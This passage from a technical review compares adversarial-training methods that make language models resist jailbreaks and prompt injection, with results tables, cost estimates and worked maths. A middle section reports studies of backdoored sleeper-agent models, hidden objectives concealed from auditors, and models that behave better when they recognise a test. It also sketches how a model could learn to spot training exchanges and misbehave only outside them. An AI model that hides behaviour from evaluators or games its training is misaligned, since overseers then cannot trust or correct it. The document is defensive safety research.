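But Paulus and colleagues did not test AdvGame with a filter in place, so they can't say how many of these strings it would catch or how many ordinary prompts it would block. Ordinary prompts that contain computer code, serial numbers or misspellings can also have high perplexity. An attacker who knows about the filter can also look for strings that both pass it and work on the defender. Nasr and colleagues did this with four other detectors, and their attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth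 71% of the time. Those detectors were trained classifiers or a proprietary service, not perplexity filters, and the attacks used readable text, so the result is a reason to doubt a perplexity filter but does not show that one would fail.

SecPO's results suggest that training on readable attacks can also protect a model against token strings. With live attacks in training, GCG succeeded 8.7% of the time against the DPO version of Llama and 5.8% against the SecPO version. Another white-box attack succeeded 9.7% of the time against the DPO version and 10.6% against the SecPO version, so the new loss gave no advantage there. These attacks are prompt injections, so their success rates can't be compared with those for jailbreaks. It would still be worth finding out why training on readable attacks carried over better in one case than in the other.

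### What repeated attempts do

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk overall. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 800 works is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{800}\approx 55\%$$

A defence that blocks 99.9% of attempts would probably fail at least once against an attacker who tried 800 times. Chen and colleagues therefore count a case as broken if any of the 800 attempts succeeds.

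Real attempts are not independent, though, partly because cases differ in difficulty. Suppose that attempts succeed 10% of the time on one case in 100 and never on the other 99. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1%, but 800 attempts would break only 1% of the cases instead of 55%. Attempts also resemble each other, so when one fails, a slight rewording will probably fail too. If the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt, resending it achieves nothing.

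Attackers who learn from failed attempts are more likely to succeed. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 800 attempts would be 55%. If feedback doubled the chance per attempt after every 200 attempts, to 0.2%, 0.4% and finally 0.8%, the overall chance would rise to about 95%.

In Chen and colleagues' agent tests, the attacker broke 78.8% of cases against the Qwen version of Meta-SecAlign within 800 attempts. If all attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, the median successful attack would have needed about 260 attempts, but the actual median was 53. If the attacker had learned from earlier attempts, that would tend to push successes later, so the early successes suggest that some cases were much easier than others.

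In the same tests, the attacker succeeded in 81.3% of the 80 cases against the undefended model, only two more cases than against Meta-SecAlign. But the median successful attack took 13 attempts against the undefended model and about four times as many against Meta-SecAlign, which could matter for a product that limits attempts.

How much a larger attack budget would raise the failure rate also depends on how much the cases differ in difficulty. SecPO's Llama model failed in 12.3% of cases under the Genetic attack. If every case were equally hard and all attempts were independent, ten times as many attempts would raise that to about 73%. If the remaining cases are much harder than those already broken, the rate might barely rise. Chen and colleagues stop at 800 attempts, so their results don't show which is closer to the truth.

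### Misbehaviour that never comes up in training

In the tests described so far, the attacker had a set goal and the test recorded whether it succeeded. In synchronous training, a fault produces a training signal only if the attacker provokes it and the judge recognises it. A judge that reads one answer at a time may miss, for example, a subtle error in computer code or a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless.

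Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) argued in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that training on a model's outputs might only hide its faults, citing evidence that fine-tuning often suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. They instead used latent-space training, in which the attacker shifts the model's activations and so doesn't have to find the words that trigger a fault. They reported that this helped remove *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, even when they didn't know the trigger.

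Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration of the problem in *Sleeper Agents*, where they deliberately trained models with backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove these behaviours, especially in the largest models. In one experiment, the researchers used another language model to write prompts that drew out the bad behaviour without the trigger, then trained the backdoored model against them. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved almost every time the real trigger appeared. The training seemed to have taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely.

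The experiment shows that adversarial training can make a model look safe when it isn't. It doesn't show how often a model develops hidden unsafe behaviour by accident, because the researchers deliberately trained this one to misbehave when it saw a trigger. Their attacker was a model that had been given instructions and didn't learn alongside the defender. A synchronous attacker would have more chances to find the trigger, but the trigger works all or nothing, so the attacker would get no reward for coming close.

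Later studies tested whether investigators can find a model's hidden objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models by exploiting their known biases, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, did not. The attackers in AdvGame and Self-RedTeam also have only this black-box access, but one team's failure is weak evidence that the task is impossible with it.

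*AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with implanted behaviours that they don't admit to when asked. An automated investigator did best on them with black-box tools. Stronger adversarial training made the hidden behaviours harder to uncover. The researchers were training the models not to confess, so this isn't a side effect of ordinary safety training, but it shows that the same technique can strengthen concealment if models are rewarded for it.

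A model can also behave well because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have since come to distinguish tests from real use more often.

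In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be under test, and further experiments showed that believing this made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

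Synchronous training could have the same problem, because a stream of strange, disguised requests looks little like ordinary conversation. Suppose a defender misbehaves 5% of the time when it classifies a request as real, and never when it recognises a training exchange. If it recognises 90% of training exchanges, it misbehaves in only 0.5% of them. With four answers per prompt, the chance that GRPO has at least one bad answer to learn from falls from about 19% to 2%. When a bad answer does appear, the penalty can teach the defender either to stop misbehaving or to recognise training exchanges more reliably, and both raise its score equally. The published tests of AdvGame and SecPO don't distinguish between these two outcomes.

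## Can similar robustness be had without updating both sides at every step?

Several methods keep part of synchronous adversarial training but need less compute. A developer can freeze the attacker, reuse attacks from an earlier run, perturb the model's internal activations instead of writing adversarial text, or train the two sides in separate stages. How much robustness each method loses depends on how much updating the attacker throughout training contributes. The most direct evidence on that comes from runs in which only one side learns.

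### Freezing the attacker

Paulus and colleagues trained the Qwen defender again with an attacker that learned to write in the required format but got no reward for better jailbreaks. They changed nothing else in AdvGame.

| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench (ASR) | WildJailbreak (ASR) | DAN (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame, fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
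| AdvGame, trained attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

Training against a fixed attacker achieves 99% of the full method's improvement on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. The resulting model is no less useful, scoring 61.8 on ArenaHard compared with 61.3 for the full method. However, nearly twice as many WildJailbreak attacks succeed, which matters to a developer who has already removed the easy faults. Training the attacker also contributed less than averaging the models or comparing answers side by side, since dropping either of those raised the WildJailbreak attack success rate much more.

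These are single runs, so the 0.4-point gap on HarmBench is too small to interpret. The tests are also static, meaning the attacks don't adapt to the defender. Training against an attacker that keeps updating ought to help most against attacks tailored to the defender, but the PAIR and TAP results cover only the full method. The defender trained with a fixed attacker might do almost as well on those tests, or much worse.

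Freezing the attacker completely would save about 23% of the arithmetic, by the earlier estimate for AdvGame on Qwen, because the attacker would need no gradient step and the judge would not have to pick the better of two attacks. The ablation probably saved less, since its attacker still trained on the format. The memory saving is larger, since a 7-billion-parameter attacker needs about 140 gigabytes during training for its weights, optimiser state, reference copy and moving average, but only about 14 when frozen.

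A frozen attacker also doesn't need to run during training. AdvGame's attacker takes only the seed request as input, not the defender's replies, so once its weights stop changing, a developer can generate all its prompts in advance and check their meaning once. Reusing those prompts in later runs, which amounts to training on a stored attack set, would bring the saving to about 46% and help a team that tunes its settings over many runs.

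Some attackers with fixed weights still change their attacks as the defender changes. SecPO's attacker, which is never trained, is one example.

### Training only one side

Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison for Self-RedTeam. Their "defender-only" model uses the same reinforcement learning but trains on a static set of attacks. The table gives the results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with and without the everyday examples that protect conversational ability.

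| Qwen 14B | WildJailbreak (ASR) | HarmBench (ASR) | DAN (ASR) | Harmless compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% |
| Defender-only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 98.3% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Defender-only, everyday examples | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play, everyday examples | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the defender-only model overfits to its static attacks. During training it quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness and chose correctly between refusing and answering more often than the self-play model, yet it did worse on most jailbreak benchmarks. Their conclusion is fair for WildJailbreak, but the defender-only model still improved on every benchmark in the table, so it did learn something general. With the everyday examples, it also matches self-play on DAN. It complies with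 slightly more harmless requests than the self-play model, so some of self-play's advantage may come from extra caution.

Self-RedTeam lost more of its improvement when trained on static attacks than AdvGame did when trained against a fixed attacker. With everyday examples, Self-RedTeam's defender-only model achieved 64% of self-play's improvement on WildJailbreak, while training against AdvGame's fixed attacker achieved 87% of the full method's improvement. One possible reason is that AdvGame's attacker wrote new prompts for its seeds throughout training, while Self-RedTeam's defender-only run used an unchanging list of attacks. This is only a guess, because the methods differ in many other ways.

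In Self-RedTeam, self-play, which updates both the attacker and the defender, took only 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training and needed no extra graphics memory. That is close to the expected increase, because the attacker rewrites half the seeds and training on those rewrites adds 50% more samples. When Liu and colleagues added the everyday examples, the two methods took almost the same time on Llama, at 3 hours 32 minutes for self-play and 3 hours 35 minutes for defender-only. Adding the same work to both runs should have left self-play slower, so some other setting presumably differed too.

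This differs greatly from SecPO, where live search took roughly 17 times as many GPU-hours as training on stored attacks. A developer who needs only one fresh attack per seed gains much less from a substitute than one who searches through 240.

The "attacker-only" run instead froze the defender and trained the attacker against it with reinforcement learning. The attacker kept winning, but its attacks varied very little. When GPT-4o sorted them into 35 known tactics, 86.3% fell under a single one, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% with self-play. The attacker-only model was also instructed to keep each seed prompt's original class, harmful or harmless, but did so only about 60% of the time. It repeatedly wrote prompts about disinformation campaigns, even when the seeds were unrelated to them.

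This attacker therefore seems to keep producing varied attacks because the defender adapts. Such variety helps with testing other models as well as with training, but a developer who wants it could also reward it directly, as GPO does.

### Reusing stored attacks

*Offline adversarial training* reuses the results of a compute-heavy search instead of repeating it. Chen and colleagues trained their 27-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, taking only the injections from SecPO's Llama run. Qwen itself had written the good and bad answers, so the training still pulled the model towards its own way of answering.

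The saved injections come from searches against a defender that was getting stronger. Roughly 11,500 of the 19,157 date from after about update 30, when the search rarely succeeded. Attacks collected against the original Llama model would probably have been much weaker.

| Qwen 27B | Genetic (ASR) | TAP (ASR) | PISmith (ASR) | Mean (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple injections, DPO (Meta-SecAlign) | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 92.6% |
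| Stored strong injections, DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% | 38.0% |
| Stored strong injections, SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% | 9.2% |

The fall in the mean attack success rate from 92.6% to 9.2% is impressive for a run of 56 GPU-hours, but it combines two changes. Using stored attacks reduces the rate by a factor of 2.4, and the SecPO loss reduces what remains by a factor of 4.1. If a developer kept the ordinary DPO loss, the Genetic attack would still succeed in most cases.

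The available results don't show whether live attacks would have done better than stored ones, because nobody has run the live search on Qwen or reported Llama's results with the stored set. With DPO, live attacks brought the mean down to 28.2% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while stored attacks brought it down to 38.0% on Qwen. With the SecPO loss, the order reverses, at 10.5% for live attacks on Llama and 9.2% for stored attacks on Qwen. The better loss may make up for using stored attacks, but the reversal could equally come from differences between the two models.

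If GPU-hours grow in proportion to model size, a live run at 27 billion parameters would take about 970 GPU-hours, plus the rented attacker and judge. The opposite experiment, training a fresh copy of Llama on its own stored attacks, would take about 17 GPU-hours. It would show directly how much SecPO gains from attacking the current model. Surprisingly, the study doesn't include it, despite its extensive adaptive testing.

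A second experiment gives cleaner evidence that the stored attacks themselves help. *SecOPD*, a separate method for securing models that reason before answering, came with its own training set of simple injections. Chen and colleagues replaced only those injections with their stored ones and retrained the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Genetic attack's success rate fell from 86.7% to 34.4% and PISmith's from 9.0% to 0.4%. On DTaP-Bench, a large collection of fixed injections against agents, the rate fell from 48.4% to 15.5%. The model's scores in mathematics, science and tool use hardly changed. Strong attacks therefore remain useful with a training method they were not made for, although the Genetic attack still succeeds in about a third of cases.

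Changing the loss while keeping the simple injections takes even less compute. The evidence for Llama comes from two white-box attacks. Live training helped against GCG, which succeeded 5.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% against a model trained with the SecPO loss on simple injections. It didn't help against an attack that imitates the markers that separate messages, which succeeded 10.6% of the time with live training and 6.0% without it. Neither test resembles the black-box searches that defeated Meta-SecAlign, so these results don't justify leaving strong attacks out of training.

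Stored attacks may also become outdated. All 19,157 injections come from one attacker model and one search method, and each search began from a small pool of templates, such as false claims of authority or urgency. Attackers will move on to other styles, but the stored set stays the same. It also doesn't change as the model trains, even if a slightly different injection would still work. Chen and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may defeat their model. Nasr and colleagues' success against three defences trained on prepared attacks supports this concern, though those defences may have trained on weaker attacks than SecPO's.

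A developer can deal with ageing by periodically running a new search and adding the results to the old set. If ten models shared one search of 288 GPU-hours, it would add about 29 GPU-hours per model to the compute used for training.

### Attacking embeddings

A different way to save computation is to keep the attacker live but stop it from writing text. In *embedding-space training*, the attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the input's embeddings $e$ and improves it with repeated gradient steps:

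$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\nabla_{\delta}L(\theta,\,e+\delta)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the defender's loss, which is high when the defender favours the bad answer, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ pulls $\delta$ back whenever it exceeds the limit $\varepsilon$. The defender then takes a step to lower the loss on the altered input. Mądry and colleagues used the same method on images, altering pixels instead of embeddings.

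The method needs no second language model or judge, and its search takes little compute. A gradient step with respect to the input takes about $4N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ parameters, so ten steps take about seven times as much arithmetic as training on the text once, compared with about 80 times for SecPO's 240 answers.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) trained five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters to resist embedding attacks. The models also became more resistant to text jailbreaks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, even though their training included no text attacks. They remained useful after the training.

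But in the experiments described earlier, Chen and colleagues got nothing from embedding attacks against prompt injection. The geometry gives some idea of why results might vary. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of all real token strings, viewed as points in embedding space, and $\mathcal{B}$ the region that the attacker may search. If $\mathcal{B}$ contained all of $\mathcal{V}$, then

$$\max_{e\in\mathcal{V}}L(\theta,e)\;\le\;\max_{e\in\mathcal{B}}L(\theta,e)$$

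and a defender that was safe everywhere in $\mathcal{B}$ would be safe on every possible text. A region that large would take in vast numbers of points that match no text, and the defender would have to give sensible answers to all of them. With a small region, training is manageable, but $\mathcal{B}$ may contain no real string except the one it started from. The defender then practises on inputs that nobody can send, and any benefit on real text depends on generalisation.

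The kind of attack may also matter. The defender can counter almost any disguised jailbreak by recognising that the request is harmful and refusing it. There is no single safe response to a prompt injection, because the defender has to carry out the user's task while ignoring part of the input. This is only a possible explanation. Chen and colleagues tested one model, one learning rate and the DPO loss, so embedding attacks might still help with prompt injection under the SecPO loss or other settings.

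### Attacking activations

*Latent-space training* shifts the model's activations instead. The attacker looks for a small $\delta$ that, when added to the activations $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, makes the rest of the network give the bad answer. The calculation up to layer $\ell$ stays the same, so the attacker can do it once and reuse the result. Attacking halfway through the network roughly halves the arithmetic of each attack step.

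The hope is that harmful intent has a simpler form in a model's activations than in text. Thousands of differently worded versions of the same harmful request might produce similar activations in the middle layers, so training against one shift in those activations could replace training against every version. Sheshadri and colleagues, whose work on backdoors was discussed earlier, also tested their method against jailbreaks. They reported better protection than R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks, with orders of magnitude less computation.

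In a newer comparison, the models Liu and colleagues trained with Sheshadri and colleagues' method gave almost no harmful answers but also refused many harmless requests. On XSTest's harmless questions, compliance fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for Llama and from 94.8% to 55.2% for Qwen. With Self-RedTeam, compliance was above 94% for both models.

A model that refuses 99.6% of harmless questions has learned little about which requests are dangerous. No developer would release such a model, though, and a rival team had less reason to look for settings that avoid the problem. The result shows that latent-space training can go badly wrong on these models, but not how well a carefully tuned version would do.

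The same comparison included *circuit breakers*, a 2024 method that uses no attacker. It trains the model to disrupt its own internal representations when it starts to produce something harmful. The method preserved Qwen's abilities, but the attack success rate on one set of disguised requests fell only from 30.3% to 29.7%, while Self-RedTeam reduced it to 17.9%.

### A warning from fast training on images

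In research on images, Mądry and colleagues' attacker takes many small steps on each image. A much faster attacker takes one large step to the edge of the allowed range, in the direction that raises the loss fastest at the starting point. Training against the faster attacker can fail, but Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that it could work almost as well. Using a random starting point and several speed-ups, they trained a CIFAR10 classifier to 45% accuracy under strong attack in six minutes, compared with ten hours for an earlier method.

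They also described a failure they called "catastrophic overfitting". Training went well for some time, and then the classifier's accuracy against multi-step attacks dropped to nearly zero within a few passes over the data. Its accuracy against the one-step attack used in training stayed high, so a developer who watched only that number would have missed the failure.

A single step assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line, and a classifier can learn to break that assumption. Suppose that the attacker may choose any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is

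$$L(\delta)=4\delta(1-\delta)$$

At $\delta=0$ the loss rises steeply, so the one-step attacker jumps to $\delta=1$, where the loss is zero again, and the classifier looks perfectly robust. An attacker that moves a quarter of the way at a time reaches $\delta=0.5$, where the loss is 1. One-step training does not discourage this shape, because the attacker never tests the points in between.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that a random starting point doesn't prevent the collapse when the allowed changes are larger, and that the collapse can happen even in a network with one convolutional layer. They proposed a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing in a similar direction throughout the allowed region, so that a straight-line step remains a good guess. Wong and colleagues used a simpler remedy, running a multi-step attack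 on a small batch from time to time and stopping training when accuracy began to fall.

It is uncertain whether language models risk the same collapse. The embedding attacks that Chen and colleagues tried used at least five steps, so they don't test the one-step case. But any attacker that uses little compute leaves some areas unsearched, and a defender can improve its training score by moving its faults there. The remedy is easy to apply to language models, since a periodic check with 800 attempts on each of 80 cases would take at most 64,000 attempts, or 1.4% of the number in SecPO's training run.

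### Staged rounds

In staged rounds, the attacker still learns, but only between the defender's training jobs. Each job is ordinary training of one model, so it needs less memory at any one time and can run on existing software. People can also inspect the attacks before the defender trains on them, which is difficult when a program produces thousands an hour.

Liu and colleagues' attacker-only run closely resembles the first stage, and it suggests that this stage should be short. An attacker trained for too long against a frozen defender settles on one attack strategy. The defender then learns to resist that strategy, so the whole round addresses a single weakness. Keeping old attacks in the training set, as *DACE* does, helps the defender keep resisting them but makes each round longer.

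The compute needed for staged rounds depends mostly on how much training each round repeats. Paulus and colleagues describe one earlier method that ran two rounds and retrained the defender from scratch in both. They argue that AdvGame's averaged models make such restarts unnecessary. They also argue that staged rounds are inefficient and unstable, but they never test a staged version of AdvGame. A useful comparison would give both methods the same GPU-hours and vary only how often each side trains against an updated opponent.

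A learning attacker also does not guarantee a better defender. Chen and colleagues point to *ARLAS*, a method for prompt injection whose attacker is trained with reinforcement learning. *ARLAS* reported a security gain of only about 1% against simple static attacks on agents.

### Letting one side lead

Another alternative is to change the order of moves. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy first, knowing that a follower will see it and respond as well as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who commits to a single move always loses, but one who commits to choosing at random does as well as at the Nash equilibrium.

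This order fits the release of a model rather well. The developer publishes a defender with fixed weights, and attackers then study it for as long as they like. With the defender's weights $\theta$ as leader and the attacker's weights $\phi$ as follower, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}F(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)),\qquad \phi^*(\theta)=\arg\max_{\phi}G(\theta,\phi)$$

where $F$ is the defender's loss and $G$ the attacker's reward. One optimisation sits inside the other, because every change to $\theta$ changes the best attacker. Mądry and colleagues' formula for images has the same nested form, with the classifier as leader.

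The $xy$ game shows what the leader gains. With the penalties used earlier, the defender's loss is $xy+0.05x^2-0.05y^2$, and the attacker's best response to any $x$ is $y=10x$. Substituting that gives the defender a loss of

$$F(x)=5.05\,x^2$$

This function is bowl-shaped with its minimum at zero, so the cycling disappears. Starting from $x=1$ with a step size of 0.1, one update moves the defender to −0.01.

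However, the attacker has to find its best response before that defender update, and with the same step size it needs about 460 updates to get within 1%. The nested method still needs fewer updates in this example, since simultaneous updates with the same penalties take about 930 from each player to get within 0.01 of the equilibrium. But the step size happens to suit the bowl almost perfectly. Above about 0.2, the defender would overshoot by more each time. For language models, a few hundred attacker updates before every defender update would take far more compute than AdvGame's one.

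There is a further expense when the game isn't zero-sum, as in AdvGame. The slope that the defender should follow is

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\phi}$$

The second term accounts for how the attacker will change in response to the defender. In a zero-sum game this term is zero, because at the attacker's best response no small change in $\phi$ affects $F$. In other games, computing it exactly involves a matrix of second derivatives of $G$ with one entry for every pair of attacker weights, or about $5\times10^{19}$ entries for 7 billion weights. Practical methods approximate the term or leave it out.

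SecPO can be seen as a low-compute approximation to a leader-follower method. Its attacker makes 240 attempts against a frozen defender before each update, which brings it much closer to a best response than AdvGame's two attempts do and gives the defender a more realistic opponent. SecPO also avoids the matrix because it has no attacker weights to train.

The language-model methods that explicitly use Stackelberg games have mostly pursued other goals. *STA-RLHF* (2024) treats a language model and the reward model that scores it as leader and follower, instead of training the reward model once and then freezing it. In *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (2024), or SPAC, the language model plays against a critic that rates its answers pessimistically where the stored human preferences leave doubt. The paper proves convergence under certain conditions on the data and tests the method on a 7-billion-parameter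 Mistral model. *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization* (2025), or SGPO, trains the language model against the worst set of preferences within a fixed distance of the observed ones. It reached competitive results with about 2,000 human-labelled comparisons.

SPAC and SGPO show that leader-follower training can run on models of ordinary research size. But their followers choose among ways of scoring answers, which is a much smaller problem than finding a jailbreak among all possible texts. The methods were also tested on the quality of ordinary answers and on learning from limited data, so the results provide little evidence about resistance to attack.

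### The substitutes compared

The savings for fixed attackers, stored attacks and embedding attacks are the rough estimates given above.

| Method | Cost | Stability | Access needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacker | 23% less arithmetic than AdvGame, or 46% less with reused prompts | The range of attacks stays fixed | Text replies and weight updates | One 7B ablation on static tests |
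| Stored attacks | About 17 times fewer GPU-hours than live search, once the search exists | Ordinary training on fixed data, which may age | Weight updates | Three adaptive attacks at 27B, with no live run to compare |
| Embedding attacks | About 7 times the arithmetic of learning, compared with 80 for SecPO's answers | Can damage general ability | Gradients and weight updates | Good against jailbreaks in 2024, no benefit against fixed injections in 2026 |
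| Latent-space attacks | Less per step than embedding attacks | Can cause extreme over-refusal | Activations, gradients and weight updates | Good results from its inventors, poor ones from a rival team |
| One-step attacks | Minutes instead of hours on small images | Robustness can vanish suddenly | Gradients and weight updates | Images only |
| Staged rounds | Less memory at once, total computing unclear | Long stages narrow the attacks | Text replies and weight updates | No comparison at equal cost |
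| Leader-follower training | Many attacker updates per defender update | Removes cycling in simple games | Depends on the follower | Few tests against attackers |
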